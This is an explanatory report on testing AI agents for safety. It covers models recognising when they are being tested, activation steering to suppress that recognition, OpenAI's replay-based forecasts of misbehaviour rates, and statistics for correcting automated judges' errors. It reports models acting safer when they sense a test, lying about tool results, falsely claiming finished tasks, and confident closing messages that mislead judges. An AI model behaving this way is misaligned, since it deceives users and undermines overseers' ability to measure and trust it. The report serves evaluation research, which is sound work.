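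To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition without changing the scenario. They look for patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany recognition, suppress them while the model works (a technique called activation steering), and measure misbehaviour again.

In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent concepts such as "fake or suspicious content". According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, these patterns had grown stronger during training and were active in the blackmail scenario. With them suppressed, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but Anthropic found that it still behaved about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, or better. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside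 organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that awareness of being tested accounted for part of its low deception rates.

The result for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was similar. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it modestly more cooperative with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, but had little effect on other tests. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two explanations from Anthropic. Either the model would be more willing to assist misuse after deployment than it was in the tests, or asking itself whether a request is a test is part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also do so after deployment.

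The second explanation makes steering experiments hard to interpret. An office agent needs a sense of "fake or suspicious content" to notice the fraudulent email. If researchers suppress that sense and the agent then pays the fraudster, the suppression may have removed its judgement as well as its awareness of the test. Suppression can also be incomplete. In Opus 4.6, it reduced stated awareness but, on at least some measures, had little effect on unstated awareness.

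Research on open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, is just as mixed. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several reasoning models towards and away from awareness of being tested, and found significant effects on safety that differed from model to model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later work in which adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. Both findings can hold if the remarks are only a by-product of recognising the test, because deleting them would then leave the recognition in place.

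The same paper describes a check on the method. Researchers trained a model to show a harmless coding habit in tests but not in real use, so they knew in advance that successful steering towards real use would reduce the habit. The steering did reduce it.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. On this evidence, awareness of being tested probably makes Anthropic's models look somewhat safer in tests than they are. For other developers' models, it is uncertain whether this awareness makes them look safer or less safe than they are.

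### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method, Deployment Simulation, that tries to close both gaps at once. Its situations come from real use, so wᵢ should be close to qᵢ. Real conversations also contain few signs of a test, so tᵢ should be close to pᵢ. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

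1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model, not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A judge model labels every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, with instructions that the researchers then freeze. The share of replies labelled as misbehaviour is the forecast.
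5. After release, the same judge with the same instructions labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The researchers applied this method to four ChatGPT models released between August 2025 and March 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lies about what a tool had returned. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Even this sample doesn't cover all real use, because the researchers left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' software and every conversation with an attached file.

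### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared their simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers only disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

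This supports using representative samples for forecasting. Prompts that testers select because an old model failed on them are useful for checking whether a new model has the same weakness, but they are a poor guide to whether users will see the behaviour more or less often.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates over 60 combinations of category and model. It uses a logarithmic scale, which suits rates that range from a few to several hundred per 100,000 replies. But a high correlation is easy to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are always rare and others always common. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates, which require no simulation.

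The most important comparison was between the simulation's forecasts and the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the forecasts would be more accurate. They scored both sets of predictions by how improbable each made the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

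The simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The researchers rightly point out that large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. The old rate was also easier to beat in the first group, where it is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

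The table shows four of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best, since anyone relying on the old rate would have missed a threefold increase. Its worst result is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search. There the forecast was about 21 times too low, while the old rate was only about three times too low. A developer who has both figures should treat a large difference between them as a reason to investigate, whichever is lower.

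Typical errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

The researchers registered only their first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at its results. After looking, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made their method look worse. They also concede that the corrected result against the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047) no longer counts as a confirmed prediction. They disclosed these details even though they were studying their own company's products.

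### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users send different messages from the old model's, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. The researchers separated the two after release by running another simulation of GPT-5.4, this time on conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Then

forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ second simulation) × (second simulation ÷ actual rate)

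Both simulations in the first factor use the same model and environment, so that factor isolates the change in the input mix. In the second factor, only the environment differs. If one factor is 2 and the other is ½, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated replies through a different software system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed.

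The input mix can still matter. Here the inputs came from the same product and from the model's immediate predecessor, so there was little opportunity for the mix to change. Even so, the rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but the researchers think that using only the most recent conversations would probably have improved the forecasts.

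### Whether the model could tell

Williams and colleagues also measured how much evaluation awareness the simulation produces by comparing GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and several conventional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment and for metagaming, the researchers' term for any reasoning about how it is being overseen.

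| | Real use | Simulated use | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | SWE-Bench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

The detector recognised between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from the conventional tests as tests. It relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework. These detection rates show that conventional tests look very different from ordinary chat, but not that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in all of them.

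The 26.8% also pools 15 sets of scenarios, and almost all of it comes from one large set about sabotaging safety research, where stated awareness appeared in 43.7% of runs. It didn't appear at all in eight of the sets. If each set counted equally, the average would be about 4.5%, which is still hundreds of times the rate in real use.

The close match between real and simulated use also has a limitation, which is that GPT-5.2 was replying in conversations it had conducted itself. A new model has to continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and the mismatch might be noticeable. Li and colleagues tested such replays across developers and found that traces of the original model remained even after a model had rewritten up to nine of the last messages. Conversations begun by Claude still looked more like real use than those begun by GPT or Gemini models. The mismatch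 may matter less between two OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4 replying in GPT-5.2's conversations, the forecast rate of stated awareness was 2.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 2.2.

### Simulating the tools of an agent

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat reply. If the office agent's next step is to search the shared drive, the replay requires the drive as it was on the day of the original task, and each later step depends on what the search returns. Reconstructing these conditions is often impossible, and connecting an unreleased agent to the live drive could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

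OpenAI's answer was to have GPT-5.4 invent the tools' replies, with much more information than such simulators usually get. The researchers took about 120,000 coding jobs that OpenAI's own staff had given to agents based on GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each. The simulator could consult:

- the original run, so that an identical tool call got an identical reply
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually execute commands
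- a database of past tool calls and the replies to them
- network services that it could read but not change

The original run is useful partly because it preserves accidents, such as a service that was briefly down. According to the researchers, unexpected tool failures often cause agents to misbehave, so a simulator whose tools always work would probably produce too low a rate of misbehaviour.

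To measure realism, the researchers showed another model based on GPT-5.4 the start of a job and two versions of its final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the added material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the model that tried to detect its output. A more capable model might still see a difference, and the agent under test may be such a model.

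The misbehaviour rates themselves provide better evidence. When GPT-5.4 redid its own jobs in the simulation, its rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones, according to OpenAI. The company also forecast that GPT-5.5, as a coding agent, would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. But the paper doesn't compare these forecasts with what GPT-5.5 did once staff were using it. The published checks after release therefore cover only chat, and the method is promising but unproven for agents.

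### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has the private conversations that the method needs. To see how well outsiders could forecast, the researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection on which Reflection measured Beam's refusals. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

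That result is respectable for conversations from 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't extend to agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) identified the six categories most relevant to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they contain few situations in which an agent could misreport its work.

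Outsiders also can't usually read a commercial model's full reasoning, which would help a judge distinguish a lie from a mistake. In the WildChat study, the average error in the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Artificial scenarios like those in conventional tests may be quite good at showing which of two models behaves better. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge the replies of 15 models from four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating high-stakes test scenarios. For the 11 models on both lists, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

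Sheahan and Carroll suggest an explanation less favourable to Petri. Its overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts or excessive compliance, and only slightly reflect the rare, serious faults it was built to find. They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge ranked the models in nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

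### What old conversations can't contain

Unlike most tests, Deployment Simulation checks its forecasts after release, but this check only compares one set of the judge's labels with another. If the judge misses half of all lies about tools, it will do so both before and after release. The forecast would then look excellent even though the predicted and measured rates were both half the true rate.

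The method also detects only failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its version to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and still relies on deliberately difficult tests for rare, severe failures.

New abilities may be the bigger problem for agents. Suppose last year's office agent could read mail and edit files but not pay invoices. The company's records would contain many clean-ups of shared folders, so replaying them could show how often the new version deletes the only copy of something. But the records would contain no payments, because nobody would have asked the old agent to make one, and fraudsters would have had no reason to send it new account numbers. The researchers acknowledge that their results come from a series of similar chat models and are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model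 can do.

The company could still replay old filing work from the records to estimate how often the agent would fail at it. When writing scenarios about payments, it could take the surrounding mail and folders from real offices, which would make the scenarios harder to recognise as tests. But it would have to guess how often fraudulent invoices will arrive, at least until the agent has been paying bills for a while.

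## How errors by the automated judge change the rate

The office agent's 3% failure rate is based on the judge's labels for 400 runs, which we have so far assumed are all correct. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of safe runs as failures, these errors alone can produce most of a 3% failure rate. A judge that misses most failures can make a true rate of 15% look like 3%.

### From the marked rate to the true rate

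Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly unsafe runs that it marks unsafe, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly safe runs that it marks safe. In practice, "truly" refers to the labels that careful human readers would give. If R is the true failure rate in the test and M is the marked rate, meaning the share of runs that the judge marks unsafe, then

M = Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R)

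The first term counts the failures that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for R gives

R = (M + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires Se + Sp to be greater than 1, meaning the judge is more likely to flag an unsafe run than a safe one.

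Suppose the office agent's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. Then the true rate R is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%, which is five runs in 400. The judge correctly marks about four of those five runs and wrongly marks about eight of the 395 safe runs, so only a third of the 12 runs it marks are real failures. The table shows the true rate for other judges that also mark 3% of runs.

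| Sensitivity | Specificity | True failure rate | Share of marks that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.5% | 68% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3% | 34% |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 15% | 100% |

With a specificity of 0.97, the judge would mark 3% of runs as unsafe even if the agent never failed, so the estimated failure rate is zero. In the last row, the judge misses 48 of the 60 unsafe runs.

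### Why false alarms dominate when failures are rare

At a true rate of 1.3%, there are about 77 safe runs for every unsafe one. Losing one percentage point of specificity therefore raises the marked rate 77 times as much as losing one point of sensitivity lowers it. In the table, raising specificity from 0.98 to 0.99 nearly doubles the estimated true rate, while lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 increases it by only a third. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio, (1 − R)/R, between the biases that small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate and the assumed sensitivity cause in its estimation method.

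Very low sensitivity can still badly distort the measured rate. A judge that catches one failure in five makes the rate look like a fifth of its true value, however rare failures are. Missed failures are much harder to find than false alarms. A tester can read the 12 marked transcripts in an afternoon and discard the false alarms, which in effect makes the specificity perfect. If four of the 12 are confirmed as failures, the estimated failure rate is 1% (4 out of 400) divided by the sensitivity. Finding the missed failures would mean searching the other 388 transcripts.

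False alarms add a nearly constant amount to the measured rate, so testers can't correct it by multiplying by a fixed factor. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 would mark 17.6% of runs as failures for an agent that truly fails in 20%, which suggests multiplying by 1.14. For the office agent, that factor would give 3.4% instead of 1.3%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends such factors for metrics where the ratio between human and judge scores is stable, but calls for human validation of safety metrics, where the judges' scores differed most from people's.

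### What agreement with humans hides

When developers check their judge, most report how often it agrees with human labels. This agreement is Se × R + Sp × (1 − R), so when failures are rare it depends almost entirely on specificity. If 3% of runs are unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with humans 97% of the time. A judge that catches a fifth of the failures and raises no false alarms agrees 97.6% of the time, while a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity agrees only 95% of the time.

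The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge's errors are false alarms or missed failures. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in everyday conversations with images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manually checked safety label in 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%). The marked failure rate in that sample would be about 10 percentage points too high if all 31 errors were false alarms, or 10 points too low if they were all missed failures.

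Two judges that agree with human labels equally often can also make different mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 runs by phone-operating agents as successes or failures, and found that the LLM judges agreed with those labels 76–91% of the time. On one subset, a judge using GPT-5.2 and another using an open-weight Qwen model each agreed with the labels in 88.8% of cases. But 6% of the runs that the GPT judge accepted as successful had failed, compared with 20% for the Qwen judge. The labels cover whether the agent completed its task, not whether it did harm.

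Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, is somewhat better than plain agreement. It is zero for the judge that labels everything safe, about 0.33 for the one that catches a fifth of the failures, and about 0.51 for the one with 95% sensitivity and specificity. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports both kappa and plain agreement. Neither measure can replace sensitivity and specificity in the correction formula.

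High agreement with a human is stronger evidence that a judge is accurate when the sample contains many examples of each label. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests phone agents against malicious instructions planted in apps, uses a judge only for runs that a programmed check of the phone's final state can't settle. A human expert relabelled 76 such runs by two agents and agreed with the judge on 70 (92.1%). A judge that always chose the most common label would have agreed with the expert on only 34.

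### Judges that mark too much and judges that miss too much

Al-Tawaha and colleagues published enough detail about their judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5 (now an old model), for others to calculate its specificity. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies by their office assistants. In each pair, one reply was written with access to memory and one without.

| What the judge labelled | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement | True rate | Marked rate |
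|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies without memory | 95% | 95% | 95.4% | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| Replies with memory | 99% | 83% | 86.7% | 20.7% | 33.6% |
| Violations caused by memory | 100% | 90% | 90.6% | 9.5% | 18.8% |

The judge missed almost no failures, but the human confirmed only 50–69% of the ones it marked. In the last row, the marked rate is twice the true rate, even though the judge and the human agreed on nine cases out of ten. The researchers therefore treat their published rates as upper bounds.

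Specificity also varied between workplaces. For replies with memory, it was about 99% on the Enron mail, 83% in a simulated medical practice and 71% in a simulated university registrar's office. Testers who measured the judge on the Enron mail and used the result to correct the registrar's rate would get about 43%, when the true rate was 21%. The human-labelled sample therefore has to come from the same scenarios as the rate it corrects. Judge error can also differ between agents, which makes it harder to compare them.

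*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) found the opposite error in a study of a working product, an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer messages, and an automated check decided which ones had failed. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Yet the researchers credit it with catching two of the nine recurring problems that people found in a smaller batch. These results are hard to reconcile, because the smaller batch was part of the same 100 conversations.

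The judge model itself recorded far more suspected bugs, writing notes about them in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The "one in five" figure therefore measures the whole pipeline and is weak evidence about how well the judge model reads transcripts.

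Correcting the rate from such a check is difficult. If the check flags nothing, M is zero and the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the sensitivity. For a check that flags 10% of runs, Zhang and colleagues calculate a true rate of 29–56%, but only as an illustration. They did not measure specificity, and their sensitivity figure counts recurring problems, whereas the formula needs the share of unsafe runs the check catches.

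The third study concerns false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. For example, it tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports 616 such cases among 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Advani then had five judge models assess 295 runs, using five versions of the instructions, and also gave some of the judges the full task specification.

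No combination scored an AUROC above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The best score on AppWorld was 0.54. The judges there saw only the agent's sequence of app calls and had to separate false successes from failures that the agent admitted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist scored 0.27 on this task, which means it ranked the runs mostly backwards.

Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words in the agents' closing messages. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it hadn't seen. He reports that it caught 72% of false successes when flagging 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. That comparison exaggerates the gap because the two were tested on different samples. The published precision figures imply that about 45% of the runs in the judge's sample were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's, so a judge that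 flagged 10% of its sample could have caught at most 22% of them. The AUROC scores are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on this proportion.

The judges in these studies erred in opposite directions largely because they answered different questions using different evidence. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave their judge a long list of possible violations and the private records the assistant had retrieved, and it marked many ordinary replies as leaks. Advani asked his judges whether the agent had finished, and on tau2-bench much of their evidence was the agent's own account. In the coffee study, most of what the judge flagged as suspicious could not affect the final verdict.

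The kind of error a judge makes also depends on its underlying model. Wang and colleagues looked at the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of these 48 runs were successes judged as failures, while with Qwen, 71 of 78 were failures judged as successes.

### Where the errors come from

Long runs are hard to judge because the evidence can be anywhere in them. The judges in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* agreed well with human annotators on whether a coding agent had read forbidden files or damaged its environment. They had difficulty judging whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. In the phone study, GPT-5-mini's errors most often came from relying too much on the last screenshot and overlooking evidence from the middle of the run. Showing the judge more of the run helps only if the screenshots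 remain legible. At about equal cost, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 sharper screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 blurrier ones.

The judge can detect some harms only by comparing several steps. In the coffee study, a customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that scores only the final reply would miss the problem, because that reply is a polite confirmation. The office agent's deletion of the contracts looks like ordinary tidying unless the judge connects it with an earlier search that found no other copy.

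Confident closing messages mislead judges and could distort a failure rate over time. Three of Advani's judges rated runs with a confident closing 0.27–0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. An agent that learns to end with confident messages could therefore lower its judged failure rate without failing less often. Hiding the closing message isn't a reliable remedy, because it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.57 to 0.55.

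Often the judge has no access to the state of the system. A transcript may include the agent's claim that it saved a file, but not the contents of the folder where the file should be. The office agent's testers could give the judge the results of a search of the payments table. But the judge can still be wrong when it has good evidence. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute 31 of the judge's 159 disagreements with the human annotator to invented evidence. In one case, the judge reported a leak about a patient named Thomas Davis, whom the reply never mentioned.

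Vague definitions of harm caused more of the disagreements in that study. In 78 cases, the judge marked standard office work as a violation, and in another 26 it treated giving people their own data as a leak, as when a student asked about his own graduation. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) gives its judge rules for several borderline cases. A blocked action counts as unsafe only if the agent had no permission for it or it was dangerous in itself. The user's consent is not enough to make an act safe, and a harmful attempt still counts if the agent then stops. Under these rules, people could still disagree about the office agent. If the bank rejects its payment to the fraudster, the payment might or might not count as unauthorised, because the user had told the agent to pay the open invoices.

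People disagree about such cases too. Two annotators independently read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations and agreed on 72 (kappa 0.61). One found 15 defective conversations and the other found nine, with eight in common. According to Zhang and colleagues, seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed. A judge's measured sensitivity is therefore probably too high if the human annotators missed the same failures it did, and its measured specificity is too low if it caught failures they missed.

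### What uncertainty about the judge adds

Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Suppose people read another 205 of the office agent's runs, drawn from the same scenarios, and find that five are unsafe and 200 are safe. The judge marked four of the unsafe runs and four of the safe ones as unsafe, which gives the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.98 used above.

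Four false alarms in 200 runs give a 95% confidence interval for specificity of about 95% to 99.2%. Over that interval, the corrected failure rate ranges from zero to 2.8%. People would need to read about 3,000 safe runs to estimate specificity to within half a percentage point. Sensitivity is even less certain, since four catches out of five give an interval of 38% to 96%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that published results usually give the judge's rate without an interval, and constructs an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test sample and the human-labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether a rate is raw or corrected, how many human labels support the correction, and which kinds of randomness the interval accounts for.

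### Moving the pass mark

A company that only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some limit can adjust the limit instead of the rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work this out as a statistical test. If α is the highest acceptable true rate, an agent exactly at that limit would have a marked rate of

α′ = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × α

Suppose the company's limit is 5%. With the office agent's judge, α′ is 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.05, or 5.9%. With a judge that detects a fifth of failures and raises no false alarms, α′ is 1%.

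The company also needs a margin for chance, so that an agent at the limit passes no more than 5% of the time. The marked rate must then be below

α′ − 1.645 × √(A + B + C)

where

- A = α′(1 − α′)/n is the chance variation in the n runs that the judge labels
- B = α²Se(1 − Se)/n₁ is the uncertainty about sensitivity, estimated from n₁ unsafe runs that people have read
- C = (1 − α)²Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ is the uncertainty about specificity, estimated from n₀ safe runs that people have read

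For the office agent, n is 400, n₁ is 5 and n₀ is 200. The pass mark is 3.0%, which allows at most 12 marked runs, so the agent only just passes. If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, B and C would disappear and the pass mark would be 4.0%, or 15 runs. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap". B and C are nearly equal here. A percentage point of sensitivity matters much less than a percentage point of specificity, but with only five unsafe runs, sensitivity is so uncertain that it lowers the pass mark almost as much as the uncertainty about specificity does.

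This judge makes it almost impossible to show that an agent meets a much stricter limit. At a limit of 1%, the same calculation allows at most two marked runs in 400. The judge would wrongly mark about eight runs even for a flawless agent, so that agent would pass only about 1% of the time.

At some point, the judge makes the test worse than using the human labels alone. For large samples, Feng and colleagues show that the judge helps only if

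(Se + Sp − 1)² × R(1 − R) > α²Se(1 − Se)/R + (1 − α)²Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − R)

With a true rate of 1.3% and a limit of 5%, the left side is about 0.008 and the right side is about 0.049. A test using only the 205 runs that people read would be more powerful than one that also used the judge's labels, however many runs the judge labelled. This is awkward for agent testing, where failures are often rare and the judge is meant to save people from reading transcripts.

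These calculations are only rough for the office agent. The method relies on normal approximations, which Feng and colleagues warn may lose precision when there are very few human labels or failures are rare. They prove that the chance of wrongly passing an agent is at most the chosen 5% plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow, so the guarantee is weakest when people have read few unsafe runs. The method also treats runs as independent, but the office agent's runs came from 40 repeated scenarios. Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot replies, which are much shorter than an agent's run.

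### When the judge's error is known only within bounds

Plugging single values for sensitivity and specificity into the correction formula ignores how uncertain they are. Shen and colleagues instead set a plausible range for each and estimate everything together. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, has three steps:

1. People label a small sample that the judge also labels. The judge alone labels a much larger sample.
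2. The human-labelled sample gives a range for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-alarm rate. The researchers use 75% credible intervals, which are wide when there are few labels and narrow as labels accumulate.
3. An algorithm searches for the combination of true failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that makes all the observed labels most probable, without leaving those ranges.

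With the office agent's 205 human labels, the ranges are about 52–89% for the judge's sensitivity and 96.3–98.7% for its specificity. The best fit is a true failure rate of about 2.1%, which lies between the 1.3% from the Rogan–Gladen correction and the 2.4% (five in 205) that people found directly, because the method uses both kinds of evidence. The ranges don't affect this estimate because the best fit already lies inside them. They matter when a small human sample would otherwise lead to an implausible estimate of the judge's accuracy.

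In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing estimators. Dividing the replies into groups by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce.

The method gives a biased estimate if the ranges exclude the judge's real error rates. Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified case where the assumed error rates are fixed values. In that case, having the judge label more data reduces the estimate's random variation but doesn't remove the bias. They also acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover setting the ranges from the same human labels that the estimate uses.

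Grouping might suit agent tests well, because specificity varied so much between workplaces in the study of office assistants. The office agent's testers could treat payments and file clean-ups as separate groups. But splitting five unsafe runs between two groups would leave very few for estimating sensitivity in each.

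## Judge errors when agents are compared, and how human checks correct them

Before a release, the company usually wants to know whether the new office agent is safer than the one it would replace. It can test this by running both versions on the same 40 scenarios and having the same judge label all the runs with the same instructions. If the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are the same for both versions, the difference between the two marked rates has the right direction but is too small, because it equals the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, a true fall of 5 percentage points looks like a fall of 3.9.

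A judge's errors depend on the runs it reads, and a new version of an agent produces different runs. Suppose an office agent's old version ended its work with "Paid five invoices, one to a new account number", and its new version writes only "All invoices paid". Even if the payments are identical, a judge that relies on the closing message will miss more of the new version's bad payments. The length of a run may matter too. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs and 18–48% among the longest. They did not rerun that analysis, and it doesn't establish that length caused the drop.

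Some monitoring tools regularly have the judge relabel a fixed set of old runs whose correct labels are known. This detects changes in the judge, but *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) points out that it can't detect errors the judge makes on the new agent version's runs, because those runs aren't in the set.

### Reusing the old version's error rates

Testers can get the new version's failure rate wrong if they correct it using the judge's sensitivity and specificity measured on the old version's runs. The table shows an example in which the two versions are equally unsafe but the judge misses more of the new version's failures.

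| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe runs | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Unsafe runs that the judge marks | 16 | 8 |
| Safe runs that the judge marks | 8 | 4 |
| Marked rate | 6% | 3% |
| Rate after correction with the old version's error rates | 5% | 1.1% |

The marked rate falls by half although nothing has improved. The correction makes the comparison worse, because the corrected failure rate appears to fall by more than three quarters.

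Li gives the exact size of this error. Let D be the change in the judge's behaviour, meaning the new version's marked rate minus the rate the judge would have given the same runs if it had kept its old sensitivity and specificity:

D = (Se_new − Se_old) × R_new + (Sp_old − Sp_new) × (1 − R_new)

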